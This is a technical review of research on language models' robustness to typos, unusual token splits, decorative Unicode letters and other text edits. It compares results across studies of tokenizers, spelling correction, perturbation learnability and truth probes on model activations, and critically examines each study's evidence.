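Testing people on the edited text can show whether it still contains enough information to classify it, but only if they know the task. In *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* (2024), annotators classified product descriptions, some with abbreviated or missing words. On one dataset, Icecat, they scored 76% on clean descriptions and 72% on edited ones. When they also saw a few similar products as examples, they scored 97% on the edited descriptions.

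Most of the annotators' errors therefore came from unfamiliarity with the categories. Without the examples, a tester might have concluded that over a quarter of the edited descriptions were unclassifiable. The 97% may be too high, because an annotator could sometimes copy the category of a similar product without understanding the description. Testing annotators on clean descriptions with the same examples would show how much the edits lower the accuracy of people who know the categories.

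Normalization works best when a program can undo the edit exactly. Unicode has many decorative versions of ordinary letters, such as circled ones, and a standard procedure called NFKC converts them back. Altıntaş and colleagues included such letters in their tests of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. Thirteen of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy. The other lost 11%, and it uses the XGLM tokenizer, which applies NFKC before doing anything else. However, this model can't distinguish a circled letter from a plain one, which would matter if the styling affected the label.

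Spelling correctors have to guess the intended words. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) reports that added noise slightly lowered accuracy at classifying Hausa texts by genre, and that automatic correction restored it to the original 78%. Because the loss was so small, this is modest evidence that correction works. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* found that neither spell-checking nor asking a language model to repair the text consistently restored accuracy on reasoning tasks.

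If correcting the spelling doesn't restore accuracy, unfamiliar spelling may still be the cause, because the corrector may have chosen the wrong words. Testers should also run the corrector on the clean text. Jones and colleagues tested a corrector that lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by 8 points. Without that baseline, testers would attribute some of the errors caused by the corrector to typos.

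### Equal length and rising severity

Typos usually add tokens, and the extra length may reduce accuracy by itself. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* describes a test of this with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 school maths problems. One version of each problem had typos, and another had neutral words added to match the first version's length.

| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
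| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Filler, such as "um" | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |

This table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that broken-up words, rather than length, cause the loss. Accuracy was 2 points (ten problems) lower with neighbouring-key typos than with padding, but 2 points higher with swapped letters than with padding. The control also reproduces too little of the original drop to explain it. In the paper's main experiment, the same model lost 18 points to neighbouring-key typos and 28 to swapped letters on these maths problems, supposedly at the same severity.

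A regression over 4,160 examples provides better support. Answers were more likely to go from right to wrong when the edit broke words into more unfamiliar pieces, and controlling for the number of tokens strengthened this relationship. But a typo that breaks up a word more may also make the word harder to recognize from its letters, so the regression doesn't fully isolate the effect of tokenization.

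The same study raised the share of misspelt words from 5% to 30%. Accuracy, averaged over four models and four benchmarks, fell steadily from 74% on clean text to below 40%. Filler words barely reduced accuracy at any level. Unfamiliar spelling or lost information could explain the steady decline better than the loss of a single cue. Some information is lost because misspelling 30% of the words will make some sentences unreadable.

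GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to neighbouring-key typos with extended reasoning (14.7 points) than without it (9.3). If unfamiliar spelling were the only problem, more time to work out the intended words might have reduced the loss. These averages come from small samples of each benchmark, so the difference needs confirming.

#### Restoring parts of the model's input

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* also includes an experiment on a model's internal computation. A language model looks up a vector for each token, then uses attention weights to determine how much each token draws on the others. The researchers ran misspelt maths problems through Llama 3.1 8B while restoring the token vectors, the attention weights or both to their values from the correctly spelt problems.

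Restoring the clean vectors recovered 56% of the 34-point accuracy loss, and restoring both the clean vectors and the clean attention recovered 71%. Restoring only the clean attention lowered accuracy further, perhaps because the model has to attend more to the pieces of a misspelt word to identify it. With only 100 problems per condition, the intervals are wide, at 24% to 88% for vectors alone and 41% to 103% for both. In the other three models, restoring the clean vectors alone gave no reliable improvement.

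### How easily a model learns to detect an edit

Some edits lower accuracy much more than others. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, proposed that models are least robust to the edits they can most easily learn to detect. They call this property learnability and measure it as follows:

1. Discard the real labels and assign each text at random to group 0 or group 1.
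2. In the training data, apply the edit to each text in group 1 with probability $p$, and leave group 0 alone.
3. Train the model to predict the group. The edit is the only useful clue.
4. Take the test texts in group 1 and measure how often the model assigns them to group 1, first with the edit and then without it.

Learnability is the difference between the two:

$$L(p) = A_{\text{with edit}} - A_{\text{without edit}}.$$

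Suppose the training set has 20,000 reviews and $p$ is 1%, so about 100 of the 10,000 reviews in group 1 contain typos. If the trained model assigns 90% of test reviews to group 1 when they contain typos and 48% when they don't, the learnability is $0.90 - 0.48 = 0.42$. It would be zero if the model ignored the typos.

Random labels keep the edit from being confounded with another property of the text. If a tester added typos only to negative reviews and asked the model to pick out the edited ones, the model could succeed by detecting negative reviews without learning anything about typos.

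Zhang and colleagues repeated this for eight values of $p$, from 0.1% to 100%. When every text in group 1 had the edit, all the models learned to detect it perfectly. The differences appeared when edited examples were scarce, so the overall score gives extra weight to small values of $p$. It is the area under the learnability curve with $p$ on a logarithmic scale. These are the averages over four models on IMDB reviews:

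| Edit | Average learnability |
|---|---|
| Spaces added or removed | 1.36 |
| Words in random order | 1.42 |
| Punctuation marks doubled | 1.50 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 1.58 |
| Random capitals | 1.72 |
| Abbreviations, such as "b" for "be" | 1.79 |
| Look-alike letters with accents and symbols | 1.93 |
| Digits for letters, such as "3" for "e" | 2.07 |

They then trained the same models on unedited text with the real labels and measured how much each edit lowered accuracy. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on IMDB, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on duplicate questions, so models tended to do worse on the edits that were easier to detect.

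The correlation doesn't show that an edit is harmful because it is easy to detect. Replacing many letters with digits changes far more of the text than a few typos do, so it is easier to detect and also leaves the model less of the original text to use. Comparing edits that change the same number of characters would help separate these effects. The 32 pairs behind each correlation (28 for Yelp) also come from only eight edits and four models, so they aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't established causation.

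They also found that training on edited text helped most with the easily detected edits, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Some of this is arithmetic. If $A_0$ is clean accuracy, $A_1$ is accuracy on edited text and $A_2$ is accuracy on edited text after retraining, then

$$A_2 - A_1 = (A_0 - A_1) + (A_2 - A_0).$$

If retraining brings accuracy back to nearly its clean level, the gain from retraining nearly equals the original drop. Anything that predicts the drop will then also predict the gain.

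The models were TextRNN, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all from 2019 or earlier. The method requires retraining a model many times, which is expensive for current language models and impossible for those whose developers don't allow retraining.

### The same text in different tokens

Retokenization changes the tokens a model receives without changing the text. A vocabulary that has a token for "cat" usually also has tokens for "c" and "at", which together spell the same word. The tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but researchers can bypass it and feed the model a different split. The text's meaning and correct label stay the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from the different tokens or their number.

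In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) on prompts whose tokens they had split either at random or into single characters. The table shows the share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
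| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Like other relative measures, these percentages don't correct for guessing. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, random splits lowered Llama's accuracy from 86.2% to 67.0%. Llama kept 78% of its original accuracy but less than half of its margin over the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Lexical Perturbations* tested the same Llama model on four of the same benchmarks with typos added, so the results can be roughly compared. The table shows the accuracy losses in points.

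| Benchmark | Typos in 10% of words | Random splits throughout the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 11.1 | 19.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 17.2 | 12.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 18.0 | 11.7 |

The studies used different prompts and got different clean scores, so the individual differences mean little. But changing the tokens of most words did only about as much damage as misspelling a tenth of them. A typo therefore seems to do more harm per word changed than an unusual token split, and token changes probably explain only part of the accuracy lost to typos. The comparison would be imperfect even if the prompts and clean scores matched, because the damage from either edit may level off as more words change.

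Unusual splits can even raise accuracy. Llama scored 14 points higher at matching code to a description when it received single characters, and 34 points higher at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers when the digits came in groups of three counted from the right, as people write them.

#### Where the robustness comes from

Zheng and colleagues found that models not yet trained to follow instructions responded to single-character prompts with gibberish such as "aam glade tio hear". They attribute this to the models treating the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitating them. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like, and most of the improvement came in the first stage of tuning.

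Some of the ability develops earlier, during initial training. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) measured how far retokenization shifted the internal activations of OLMo 2 7B at different points in that training. The shifts shrank as training went on in every layer they examined except the last, where the average shift grew. Typos, included for comparison, followed a similar pattern. The model had learned to represent different versions of a text more similarly, but it still distinguished between them.

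#### Other languages

Most of this work is in English, which tokenizers handle unusually well. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks.

| Model | Average relative loss, random splits | Average relative loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
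| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's accuracy fell on average about twice as much as Zheng and colleagues had measured in English, though the tasks differed. It fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Retokenization can hardly change how text in those languages is split, so a small drop in accuracy there would not be evidence of robustness.

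#### Training with varied tokens

Developers can train a model on text split into tokens in several ways. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, did this with a task about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, random splits lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 29.8%. After fine-tuning on varied splits, its accuracy stayed nearly constant however many splits the test contained, and it did as well as before on normally tokenized text.

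Giving a model ten worked examples with unusual splits, without retraining it, helped less. With ordinary examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% when the question had unusual splits. With heavily split examples, it fell from 86.4% to 80.7%.

Ghosh and Jyothi also found that fine-tuning on varied splits of English text improved robustness in other languages. To use this training as a control for typos, a tester could fine-tune one copy of a classifier on clean text split into its normal tokens and another on the same text split in varied ways, then test both on typos. Neither copy would have been fine-tuned on misspellings, so if the second did better, that would suggest that changes in the tokens cause part of the accuracy drop.

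### Comparing tokenizers

TokSuite instead varies the tokenizer and keeps the text fixed. The benchmark has about 5,000 items in five languages, all edited versions of simple questions, such as one about the capital of France. Native speakers curated the edits. The table shows the share of its accuracy each model lost on some of the English edits, and on average over all eleven categories, including those in other languages.

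| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos, scanning errors and spacing | Decorative letters | Average, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 53% | 24% |

The byte-level model's advantage is narrower than its reputation suggests. It did best on English spelling and grammar errors but was close to average on the noisier edits, and three models with larger vocabularies matched its overall score. TokenMonster did best overall with a vocabulary built only from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did well because it tends to split a word the same way regardless of capitalization or spacing.

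The differences between these models are mostly due to their tokenizers. But the tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm and treatment of spaces, so the results don't show which property matters. Every model also lost at least 10% of its accuracy to English typos and similar noise, so none of these tokenizers solves the problem.

The losses may be somewhat too high because Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that over 70% of the models answered correctly. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, which are less likely to stay correct after any change to the question. This selection affects all fourteen models, so it is a bigger problem for the size of the losses than for the comparison between models.

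Making the model larger didn't help much. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters each lost 26%, and the model with 7 billion lost 22%. These models are small and received little training by current standards, but commercial-scale models were only modestly more robust on the same test.

### Familiarity and a model's internal activations

A model may fail on edited text because its output doesn't reflect the knowledge it encodes, or because the edit has disrupted that knowledge. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes like Klein's to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations.

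Earlier researchers had trained such probes on clean statements and found that they often failed on other kinds of text. The probes themselves could have caused these failures, so Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text with the same edit, such as typos, stray punctuation or the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. This applies the retraining control from the worked example to the probe and leaves the language model unchanged.

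They estimated how unfamiliar a text was from its perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict. For tokens $u_1, \ldots, u_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A check on OLMo, a model with public training data, confirmed that perplexity was closely related to how often the phrases in a statement appeared in that data.

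The AUC measures how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. It is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On simple, clean statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as typos, punctuation noise and unusual word order raised the perplexity. It also fell on questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form.

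Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all the results. Translating the statements into French or Spanish barely changed the perplexity but lowered the AUC considerably, though machine translation errors could account for some of that loss. Negating the statements, which reversed whether they were true, affected neither measure. The decline also varied greatly between models, and was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but almost flat for Gemma 3 4B. Some topics with unusual vocabulary, such as electrical engineering, declined less than more familiar ones, such as American history.

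Perplexity also rises when typos make a statement unreadable, so these results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of lost information. Because the probes use only the activations at the last token, a typo or stray mark at the end of a statement could also lower accuracy more than one elsewhere. Repeating the experiment with retokenized statements would address the problem of lost information, since the input would become less familiar to the model while every letter stayed the same.
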